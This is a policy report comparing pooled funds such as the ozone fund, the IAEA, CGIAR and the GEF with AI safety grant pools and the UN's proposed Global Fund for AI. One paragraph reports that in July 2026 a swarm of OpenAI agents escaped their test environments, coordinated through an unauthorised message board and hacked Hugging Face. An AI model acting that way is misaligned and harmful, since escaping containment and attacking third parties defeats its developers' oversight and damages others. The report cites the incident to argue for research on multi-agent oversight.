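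Dues have covered most of the test-ban commission's costs for almost 30 years, but in 2001 the United States stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections, while continuing to support the monitoring stations. The commission has frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms, and its head calls voluntary support "increasingly critical" (CTBTO (2026)). That support includes money from the EU and software from France's atomic energy commission that checks the quality of station data (CTBTO (2025)). These gifts improve a network that already has a regular income, and running hundreds of stations on gifts alone would be harder.

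### Where inspectors can go and what they can measure

IAEA inspectors need governments to give them access, however much money the agency has. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed an undeclared weapons programme, much as the ozone fund checked the factories it knew about. Governments responded with an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors see more places, but it applies only in countries that agree to it. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear facilities damaged by Israeli and US bombing in June 2025, and the agency can't verify what happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. In November 2026 Iran refused to discuss new inspections while under threat of attack (Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

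Inspectors who gain access to a site have something definite to measure. The IAEA plans its work around the amounts from which somebody might make a bomb, about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and its inspectors can weigh material, seal containers and take samples. An AI model can be copied in minutes, and no agreed quantity separates a harmless model from a dangerous one. The IAEA and the test-ban organization are also based on treaties that specify what members must declare or allow, so their staff do not have to negotiate a new basis for each inspection.

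The test-ban network depends less on the suspected country's cooperation, because shock waves can be detected from across borders. It can still miss a very small explosion, or one in a large underground cavity that muffles the tremor. To address this, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, but nobody can order one until the treaty is in force. In the meantime, the commission holds practice inspections, and it chose Namibia for its 2026 exercise.

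## Existing and proposed pooled funds for AI

No treaty obliges governments to pay for AI safety research, whereas members of the IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organization must pay dues that fund verification. The existing AI pools rely on voluntary contributions from companies, foundations and a few public bodies, and the largest of the three described here has about £27 million. The United Nations secretary-general has proposed a $3 billion fund, but it would help poorer countries build and use AI, which would mainly benefit those countries.

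### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started the AI Safety Fund. Its philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund received more than $10 million for independent research.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. It awarded the first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had invited to apply, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants funded work on new ways of evaluating models, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Inviting applicants is a quick way to begin, but it favours people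 the administrator already knows. The fund planned open competitions for later rounds.

The first-round rules limited grants to research on versions of models that developers had already deployed. This makes access easier, since researchers can often use such models as ordinary customers. But a developer decides whether a model is safe to release before deploying it, and its own staff may have been using the model for months by then. Research under this rule can improve the methods for testing the next model, but it comes too late to affect the release of the one it studies.

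In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The fund had distributed two rounds of grants by then or soon afterwards. It now plans to spend its remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum announced new grantees in December 2025.

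The change of administrator weakened the fund's independence, because the Forum now manages grants to researchers who study its members' models. The Forum may manage them fairly, and a grant for a general testing method leaves less room for influence than one for testing a particular product. Still, a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to avoid a project that might embarrass a member. A fund of $10 million can hardly afford the separate trustee, board and implementing bodies of a large pooled fund, but it could hire another outside administrator.

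The AI Safety Fund is a pooled fund but not a multilateral one, since no government pays into it or helps to run it. It also has no regular replenishment, so it will close when its money runs out unless its donors contribute again.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger and has public money from more than one country. The British government announced it in summer 2025. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million, of which OpenAI had promised £5.6 million (about a fifth), according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

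Besides the institute itself, 14 organisations support the project:

- **Public bodies:** Australia's AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).
- **A research institute:** the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Philanthropic funders and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

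The institute awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If those 60 projects used all £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000.

Alignment research is close to a best-shot good, because one effective method could make models safer everywhere. This would normally favour funding a few strong teams, but spreading the money over 60 projects makes sense while nobody knows which approach will work. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, supported the fund partly because she thought independent teams should test different assumptions. However, a grant of £450,000 pays for only a few researchers for two or three years. If the most promising ideas require large experiments on frontier models, the fund will have to give much more to fewer teams or persuade developers to run the experiments.

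It already offers researchers computing power and mentoring by the institute's scientists. Amazon's contribution includes credits for its own cloud services. The credits help university teams that could not otherwise afford the work, but they resemble a return rule because researchers can spend them only with Amazon. They are worth less to a fund than the same amount in cash, which it could spend with any supplier or use to hire staff.

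Seven experts advise the project, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, and another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and do not mean that anyone favoured a particular project, but they make it more important to have clear rules about when an adviser must withdraw from a decision.

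OpenAI has said that its money does not affect which projects the institute selects, and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals its reviewers have already approved. This protects individual decisions better than an earmark would, but it does not remove all influence, because an institute that wants the company to contribute again has some reason to choose research topics the company likes. CGIAR's advisers had a similar worry about a strategy that seemed aimed at funders.

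The Alignment Project therefore has contributors from several countries, but one country manages it. Australia and the Canadian institute do not have votes comparable to those that governments hold on the ozone fund's Executive Committee. In return, the project makes grants quickly. It awarded its first grants about seven months after the British government announced it, faster than the Pandemic Fund's latest round.

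National management would be a greater obstacle if the project tried to raise hundreds of millions of pounds. Other governments may not want to give large sums to a fund that one government controls, and a British minister could cut the institute's budget or change its priorities without asking them. This matters less at the current size, and a larger membership would probably slow decisions. The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

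### A call for research on interacting AI agents

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, started a smaller pool with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports it. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $10 million for research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers anywhere could apply by 9 August for up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. The full $10 million would cover 33 grants at the lower limit or ten at the higher one. The partners expected to announce the winners in the autumn.

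The call concerns interactions between agents with different owners. In a hypothetical online market, a shopper's agent from one company negotiates with a shop's agent from another and pays through an agent from a third. Each company can test its own agent, but the agents may behave differently together, for example by settling on higher prices or passing on an error. A realistic test market would help all three companies, so each has a reason to wait for another to build it. The call offers money for such test environments. It also covers the behaviour of large networks of agents, the systems they use to establish identity and reputation, and ways for people to oversee them.

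An incident a month later, in July 2026, showed why groups of agents need study. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could at least examine its own systems, but when agents come from several developers, no single company has all the records.

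ARIA is the only government body among the partners, so the call's public money comes from just one country. The call is also a single round of grants, and no standing fund exists to continue the work.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than $10 million | More than £27 million | Up to $10 million |
| Public bodies that contribute | None | British and Australian | British |
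| Developers of frontier AI that contribute | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Google |
| Manager | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Multilateral contributors | No | Yes | No |
| Multilateral management | No | No | No |

Developers contribute to all three. They have good reason to, because alignment research is a joint product that makes their own models more reliable and also protects people who never use them. A company will tend to support research that helps its products, and has less reason to pay for research that might show its product should not be on sale.

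### Pools and single grants

Pooling has not so far raised the largest sums. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that works partly on AI policy. Even the smaller grant was about three times the size of the AI Safety Fund, which had eight donors.

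A single grant is also simpler. The donor and the recipient sign one agreement, and the money can support an organisation's general work for several years. Contributors to a pool have to agree on a purpose, an administrator and a method of choosing projects, which is a lot of negotiation for $10 million.

However, the recipient of a single large grant depends on one donor and has to find new funding if that donor changes its priorities. The donor can also ask for influence that a contributor to a pool would rarely get. The 2017 grant gave the head of Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board, which he held until 2021. He wanted the seat so he could press for safety, but another donor could use one for its own interests. A pool with several large contributors can survive the loss of one of them, and it lets governments support research without each having to employ specialists to judge it.

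### Who pays for evaluation today

The three pools pay for research, including research on how to test models, but none pays evaluators to test every important new model. Such testing requires permanent staff and a steady income, which comes from governments, donors and the models' developers.

Some governments finance their own AI safety institutes. The United Kingdom started with £100 million in 2023, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within its national standards agency. Public funding makes these institutes independent of AI companies, but not of their own governments, which may want to attract AI investment or protect a national company. Most countries have no such institute and rely on what others publish.

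Donors support METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks without help. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Other evaluators are businesses. Irregular, a security company that had raised $80 million from investors by 2025, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

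A paying customer can influence an evaluator without asking for anything improper. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer. A critical report might cost it that $4 million, while overlooking a problem may cost it nothing for years. The IAEA avoids this conflict of interest by charging dues instead of inspection fees. A developer can also pay for testing without choosing the evaluator or negotiating its fee. This would address developers' reasonable objection that testing is part of the cost of making a safe product and that the public should not have to pay for it.

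Even with money from donors or taxpayers, an outside evaluator depends on the developer for access to models. It can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, and a useful test may require a version without some of the safeguards. Unless a law requires access, an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may get less time with the next model, or none. IAEA inspectors have the same difficulty when a government keeps them out, but most of them can cite a treaty when they ask for access.

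### The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI

The United Nations proposal began with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts formed in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country should have at least a basic ability to use and adapt AI. The advisers thought no existing fund was large enough for this or had the right mandate. The UN's pooled funds had difficulty raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay national governments directly.

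The UN's member states then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance such work through voluntary contributions. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy, while those in tier 4 train their own large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no AI strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

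The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has basic computing equipment in its universities or government, a small group of specialists, and trials of AI in fields such as health and farming. If 50 countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get $60 million, or $15 million to $30 million a year. That could pay for training, local data and a modest computing centre. It would be far too little to pay for a frontier model, which the report does not propose funding.

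A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, including recipient representatives, would guide decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, as they do at the Pandemic Fund. Small donors and civil society would have a separate advisory group, with limits on the weight of commercial interests. The report leaves open how many votes donors and recipients would have, one of the first questions that developing countries settled in the ozone fund. It also proposes closing the fund once the goals are met, unlike most of the funds described so far.

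Guterres suggested paying the fund's grants in stages as a country meets agreed targets, following the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Targets can protect donors from waste, but they are easier to set for medicines delivered than for the ability to use AI. A ministry could meet a target for a national AI strategy by hiring a foreign consultant to write one. A country that misses its targets because it has too few trained officials may also be the one that most needs the next payment.

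#### Raising the money

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The report also suggests that technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The income would be:

Income = donation rate × value of the transactions covered

At the higher rate, companies would need to include $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion, and $6 trillion to raise $3 billion. At the lower rate, raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of transactions, roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. The companies could spread this over several years, but the lower rate would still raise little unless nearly all the large companies took part.

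The report points to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health organisation. That is about $130 million a year, and at that rate a $3 billion fund would take more than 20 years to fill. Governments also required passengers to pay the ticket charge by law, whereas a technology company could refuse to join the proposed scheme and keep the money while its competitors paid.

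A fund could also borrow. Gavi, the vaccine organisation, has used bonds backed by governments' legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. Investors provide the money at once and the governments repay them. The report suggests similar bonds for AI infrastructure such as data centres. Vaccination protects a child for many years, but AI chips may be out of date after about five, so donors could still be repaying the bonds long after the countries had replaced the equipment. Bonds would be better suited to buildings and power supplies, which last longer.

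#### Local and global benefits

Most of the benefits would be local. For example, if a health ministry learns to adapt an AI system for its own clinics, its patients gain. There may be a good case for helping a poor country do that, but the case is the same as for other development aid. The proposal has no test of global benefit, so in this respect it resembles the adaptation funds more than the GEF.

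Some of the work could also make people in other countries safer. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), citing a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that AI models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. If testers in Kenya find that a model gives dangerous answers in Swahili, their finding also helps Swahili speakers in Tanzania, and the developer may fix the fault for everyone.

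According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a UN envoy said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents involving AI systems, while low-income countries have six. An attacker could use poorly defended computers in one country to reach others, so paying for another team in a low-income country may protect more people than paying for one in a high-income country. The fund would contribute to AI safety if it paid for such teams and for local testing, but these are a small part of a plan concerned mainly with skills, computing power, data and models.

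#### Where the proposal stands

In February 2026 Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of the range. In his New Delhi speech, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he called this less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, of which there are very few. The comparison shows that the industry could afford the fund, but gives no reason for any one company to pay for it.

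In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Berker (2026). In mid-September dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described it as something he had called for. On 23 November he spoke of a fund he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The fund was therefore still a proposal nine months after he announced the target. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

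Governments have been quicker to accept a less expensive part of the plan, a UN-supported network for sharing AI training and expertise that now has 27 centres in five regions. Countries can join such a network with staff and institutions they already have, whereas a new fund needs money from parliaments that are cutting aid.

### What governments signed in autumn 2026

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Three declarations that autumn called for more testing and oversight, which would cost money.

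On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, published a call for control of frontier AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside experts to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They said UN members should consider a new international body to set standards and check compliance. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. None of the reported demands required the signatories to pay for the body or the evaluations.

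Some of the missing countries signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed it with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed what he called the Paris Call for AI Security, so others may have joined after the meeting.

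The Paris signatories made more specific commitments. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They also agreed to create a public collection that could include testing methods and tools. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

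The public collection would be a public good, but somebody would have to maintain it, replace tests that had become too easy for models and decide which findings were too dangerous to publish. The declaration does not assign these costs to anyone, create a fund to meet them or specify who should pay the independent evaluators. Without a further agreement, the existing mix of government institutes, donors and companies will have to do the work.

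Macron has suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. This could persuade developers to take part, as the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade encouraged countries to join. But the ozone treaty also paid poorer countries to comply, and the Paris Declaration has no equivalent.

The third meeting, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November, did more to address poorer countries' needs. Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and help for countries that cannot do this work alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. The organisers did not intend to produce a treaty or binding rules.

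The Bridgetown summit called on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that most AI systems run on, to give countries a basic level of computing power. A regional pool would be cheaper than separate facilities if countries needed the chips at different times, though they would have to agree on who gets them first. As reported, neither proposal included an amount or a list of contributors.

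None of the three declarations includes money, but they can still be useful, because governments often agree on a purpose before they agree on a budget. They signed the ozone treaty nearly three years before they created its fund. The United States and China, the largest potential contributors, are also the hardest to recruit, and they signed neither the September call nor the original Paris Declaration. In September Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Security Council that international talks about AI must not become a form of world government for it, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A fund that depended on American dues would therefore have poor prospects at present. A fund that began with the governments already willing to sign would have fewer contributors but could start sooner.

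## What the funds have in common and where they differ

Governments that want to start a pooled fund have many existing models to choose from. The table compares the main ones.

| Fund | Pays for | Benefit condition | Who contributes | Who decides | Earmarking | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Replacing chemicals that harm the ozone layer or climate | Global, defined by treaty | Developed countries, by assessed share | Developed and developing countries, with equal votes | Up to 20% as bilateral projects | Near-complete phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals |
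| GEF | Environmental projects | Global | Donors, voluntarily | Double majority of countries and money | Little | Clear global purpose, unreliable cost figures |
| Adaptation Fund | Adapting to climate change | Local is enough | Levy on carbon credits, then voluntary donors | Board with a developing-country majority | Little | Income fell with the carbon price |
| CEPI | Vaccine development | Access for all countries | Governments and foundations, voluntarily | Board with a third of votes for funders | Some | Early support for COVID-19 vaccines, unequal access |
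| Pandemic Fund | National defences against outbreaks | Local, presumed to protect others | Governments and foundations, voluntarily | Contributors and recipients, with equal votes, plus three others | Little | Heavy demand, effect on outbreaks unclear |
| CGIAR | Agricultural research | Results useful to many countries | Donors, voluntarily | Mainly funders | Heavy | About $10 of benefits per dollar, on average |
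| Eurostars | Research by small firms | None | National agencies and the EU | Experts rank, agencies pay | Return rule | Weaker projects funded ahead of better ones |
| ESA | Space programmes | None | Assessed for science, mostly voluntary otherwise | Member states | By programme, with a return rule | Record pledges, restricted choice of suppliers |
| CERN | Particle physics | None | Members, by assessed share | Member states | Little | Steady money for shared machines |
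| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear inspections | Global | Members, by assessed share | Board proposes, all members approve | Heavy on voluntary top-ups | Wide coverage on a frozen budget |
| CTBTO | Detecting nuclear tests | Global | Signatories, by assessed share | Signatories | Little | Detected North Korea's tests |
| Alignment Project | AI alignment research | None | Governments, companies and foundations, voluntarily | UK AI Security Institute | Some help in kind | 60 first grants, too early to judge |

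Funds with compulsory dues mostly have narrow tasks. Governments accept such dues for phasing out a list of chemicals or running an accelerator, where they know roughly what the money will buy. Funds that choose among many possible projects usually depend on voluntary contributions. Developing countries hold about half the seats in the ozone fund, the GEF and the Pandemic Fund, which all depend on those countries acting at home. In funds that mainly depend on scientists, such as CGIAR, the governments that pay keep most of the control.

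The twelve funds differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single rule, but comparing them can reveal cases where a general claim fails. Fund designers often rely on four such claims: that a strict global test improves spending, that local benefits attract recipients, that return rules attract contributors, and that pooling works better than earmarking.

### Strict tests of global benefit

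*Trust Fund Support for Development* (2011), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, provides the best support for a global test. It examined eight countries and 36 programmes financed by trust funds, which hold money that donors give the Bank, or another organisation, for an agreed purpose. It found that trust funds added more when they paid for global public goods than when they topped up a country's own development spending, because development banks are organised around individual countries and neglect problems that cross borders.

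However, that finding holds up much better for a fund's overall purpose than for its individual grants. The GEF's test for global benefits led its staff to leave villagers' losses out of the plan for a forest reserve in Ghana, and pavements out of bus projects in Accra and Hanoi. All 26 projects in its adaptation pilot met the test, but the pilot became largely a conservation programme. The ozone fund, which has the best results in the table, hardly needs such a test because the treaty already lists the chemicals it controls.

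### What attracts recipients

Local benefits seem to attract recipients, but countries also take part for other reasons. In the Pandemic Fund's first round, countries asked for more than seven times what it awarded. The ozone fund attracted 144 countries, even though the new refrigerators kept food no colder than the old ones, because it paid the extra cost of meeting a treaty that also restricted trade with countries outside it.

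Countries with a great deal to gain from a grant can still receive nothing if their governments can't produce a competitive application. Haiti and the Central African Republic badly need better disease surveillance, yet neither had won a grant after three rounds.

Recipients also care about who decides what the benefit should be. Officials told the World Bank's evaluators that global funds asked for plans and reports that duplicated existing ones, and set conditions that did not suit their countries. Rwanda, for example, saw AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as parts of a wider health problem, and had difficulty persuading the Global Fund to strengthen the country's health system as a whole. Rwandan patients still benefited from the Fund's money.

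### Return rules and contributors

ESA's record pledges and the popularity of virtual pots suggest that governments prefer their money to be spent in their own countries. They don't seem to insist on it, since they also fund CERN and the Human Frontier Science Program, neither of which guarantees a return. The ozone fund is an even clearer exception, because its contributors pay for factories in other countries, some of which compete with their own.

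A return rule may still be more useful to a voluntary fund than to one backed by a treaty. CERN and the ozone fund both have agreed scales of payment, which partly substitute for a return rule by assuring each government that others will pay too. CEPI and the GEF have neither a return rule nor compulsory dues, and both have recently struggled to raise money.

### Experiments with a local and a global good

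Economists have tested directly whether people will pay for a global good when a local one is also on offer. Fellner and Lünser (2008), in *Cooperation in Local and Global Groups*, put 128 students into groups of eight, each made up of two local groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every student received 20 points to keep, give to a good that benefited the local four, or give to one that benefited all eight. A student's payoff for the round was:

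Payoff = 20 − *l* − *g* + 0.4 × *L* + *a* × *G*

Here *l* and *g* are the student's own gifts to the local and global goods, *L* is the total that the local group gave to its good, and *G* is the total that all eight gave to the global good. The value of *a* was 0.2 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half.

| Use of one point | Return to the giver | Return to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
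| Give to the local good | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Give to the global good, *a* = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Give to the global good, *a* = 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

A selfish student keeps everything, but when *a* is 0.3, the eight students do best as a group if they all give everything to the global good.

When the two goods were worth the same in total, students gave an average of 10.9 points to the local good and 1.4 to the global one. When the global good was worth 50% more, they gave 4.6 points locally and 5.7 globally. But global giving fell steadily, and in the second half of the game it dropped below local giving, which held up. Students could see what each member of their local group had given, with the most generous highlighted, while gifts to the global good were anonymous. The decline may therefore be due as much to this anonymity as to the size of the group.

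Blackwell and McKee (2003), in *Only for my own neighborhood?*, had reached a more hopeful result with a similar design. As the return on the global good rose, people gave more to it from money they would otherwise have kept, and gave no less locally. Fellner and Lünser give this little weight because the study had only one independent observation for each version of the game. Participants in the same group influence one another, so their choices can't count as separate evidence.

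Later work mostly agrees with Fellner and Lünser. *Multilevel Public Goods Game* (Catola, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2020) held the giver's return from the local good at 0.6 and varied the return from the global good from 0.15 to 0.6. A higher global return shifted money from the local good to the global one but did not raise total giving. *Leveling up?* (Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues, 2019) ran a version with 616 people in German cities, some of whom knew that their local group consisted of neighbours. Those who knew this responded to a better regional good about as strongly as the others did.

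Attachment to the local group also varies. *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2010) found that participants from the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan all gave more to the small group's public good, though their patterns differed. *Globalization and human cooperation* (Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues, 2009) studied adults in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Participants divided ten tokens, each worth about 50 US cents, between envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World" (*Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*). National Geographic's *Globalisation increases cooperation at an international scale* reports that people in more globalised societies cooperated more at the world level. A further analysis, *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local,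 national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023), found that people who identified with humanity as a whole supported local and national goods just as strongly as global ones.

Governments differ from these participants. Fellner and Lünser's students earned about €8 each and could not negotiate, whereas a government spends other people's money, can make its payment depend on what others do, and usually knows what they have promised. The experiments may be a better guide to voters than to governments, since voters can punish a government for spending abroad. Still, a more attractive global fund may draw money away from other good causes, as the better global good did in the laboratory. The World Bank's evaluators found no clear evidence that trust funds had increased total aid, because donors generally took the money from a fixed aid budget.

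### Earmarking across organisations

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) reports that earmarked money grew from almost none of the resources of international development organisations in 1990 to more than half by 2020. It examines evaluations of 7,571 projects from the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). For the World Bank, it compares projects that received some trust fund money with projects that received none, controlling for country, sector, year, project size and whether the project was a pilot.

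The Bank's independent evaluators grade the quality of its work on each project from 1 to 6. Earmarked projects scored 0.06 lower on average, equivalent to six projects in every hundred dropping by one grade. The difference in cost was much larger, with earmarked projects costing around 1.5 times as much to supervise in a sample of about 3,090 projects. Heinzel and colleagues attribute both differences to the extra reporting and other conditions that donors attach to their money.

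Donors might also earmark money for projects that suit them politically and would have gone badly anyway. To account for this, Heinzel and colleagues relied on donors' preference for some types of World Bank loan over others. They predicted whether a project was earmarked from how common earmarking was among loans of its type that year, and again found lower grades and higher costs for earmarked projects. This method works only if the type of loan does not affect performance in some other way, a possibility they could partly allow for but not rule out.

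Several of the study's other results limit what it can say about pooling:

- Earmarking lowered the grades for the Bank's own work, but not for whether projects achieved their aims.
- The effect was statistically clear only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At IFAD, earmarked projects scored slightly higher, though the difference could be chance.
- Projects that donors financed alongside the Bank, instead of through a trust fund, did not get lower grades, although they did cost more.

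The study's "earmarked" projects also probably include some that pooled money paid for, because many donors can pay into one trust fund. A government that contributes to a new fund for a single subject is pooling its money with other governments, but to the organisation that carries out the work, the money is earmarked. The study therefore compares general budgets with money for set purposes, not a pooled fund with separate grants for the same purpose.

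*Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid* (Heinzel and Reinsberg, 2024) also found that earmarked World Bank projects achieved less, in this case for economic growth. That is more worrying than a lower grade for the Bank's work. However, Reinsberg is an author of at least four of the earmarking studies listed by the University of Glasgow's *School of Social & Political Sciences*, so the findings are not fully independent.

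### What the World Bank's evaluators found

The 2011 evaluation comes closer to testing pooling, because it compared trust funds with one donor to those with several. Donors had put $57.5 billion into trust funds at the Bank in fiscal years 2002 to 2010. Funds with several donors were generally better at coordinating aid and saving effort, but among funds for a single country, those with one donor did just as well. Donors also complained that coordinating with each other took too much time.

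Some cases in the table also count against pooling. When CGIAR's managers had to cut spending for 2026, they took pooled money away from crop breeding, the work with the strongest record. The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund pays for work that members were slow to accept in the regular budget, so refusing earmarked money might have meant less protection against theft and sabotage.

Heinzel and colleagues report that earmarked money mostly supplemented organisations' general budgets rather than replacing them. The World Bank's evaluators found no clear increase in total aid. Both findings can be true because a donor can give an organisation more by spending less on its own programmes. An organisation's director may therefore welcome an earmarked grant that doesn't increase total spending on the problem.

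The record was mixed for funds, including the GEF, where the Bank serves as trustee but does not supervise how others spend the money. The evaluators asked the Bank's executive board to approve each new such fund and to receive regular reports on results. According to a follow-up by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's management accepted the principle of board approval but declined to provide the reports, because it considered each fund's governing body responsible for judging its results. This keeps the roles separate, but it means no one is responsible for comparing the funds.

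At the GEF, the Bank is trustee, hosts the secretariat and carries out projects. A further evaluation in 2013 found that the Bank's interests did not always match the GEF's and that this had made their cooperation less effective over time, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Environment trust fund goals conflict with World Bank* (2014). The Bretton Woods Project is a long-standing critic of the Bank, but these conclusions came from the Bank's own evaluators.

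### Dependence on the United States

The United States owes about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and about a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If a member that pays 25 per cent stops, the others must each pay a third more to make up the loss. If the United States stopped paying its 22 per cent share of the UN's regular budget, the other members would each have to pay 28 per cent more. The other members of the chemical weapons organisation did not make up for late American payments in 2026. The IAEA's proposed reserve of €37 million would cover about four months of American dues.

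Voluntary funds have even less protection. The United States cut aid deeply in 2025, depriving agricultural research of one of its main supporters, though it still paid for work it had chosen itself at one CGIAR centre, CIMMYT. It also left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. He has since ordered withdrawal from dozens of other international bodies, including the UN climate convention, which the GEF serves.

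Funds that receive no money from the American government also often depend heavily on one contributor, such as Germany at CERN or OpenAI at the Alignment Project. Having many contributors does little to protect a fund if one pays far more than the rest. The Global Evaluation Initiative (2025), which helps countries evaluate their public policies, received about $18.4 million from 13 governments and agencies in its first five years. Its annual income fell after Sweden, a major donor, stopped paying.

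A fund with several large contributors is still vulnerable if they all cut at once. Aid from rich countries fell sharply in 2025, and the GEF's donors pledged less in 2026 than in the previous replenishment. Several governments are under pressure to spend more on defence, so a fund that replaced American money with European money could still lose much of it in a single year.

### The funds that left little record

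Most of the funds in the table have operated for many years and produced enough accounts and evaluations for outsiders to study. *Does the World Bank have too many trust funds?* (Edwards, 2023) reports that the Bank alone administered some 360 trust funds in 2023, many of them idle. Idle funds leave few records, and proposals that never attracted a contributor leave even fewer.

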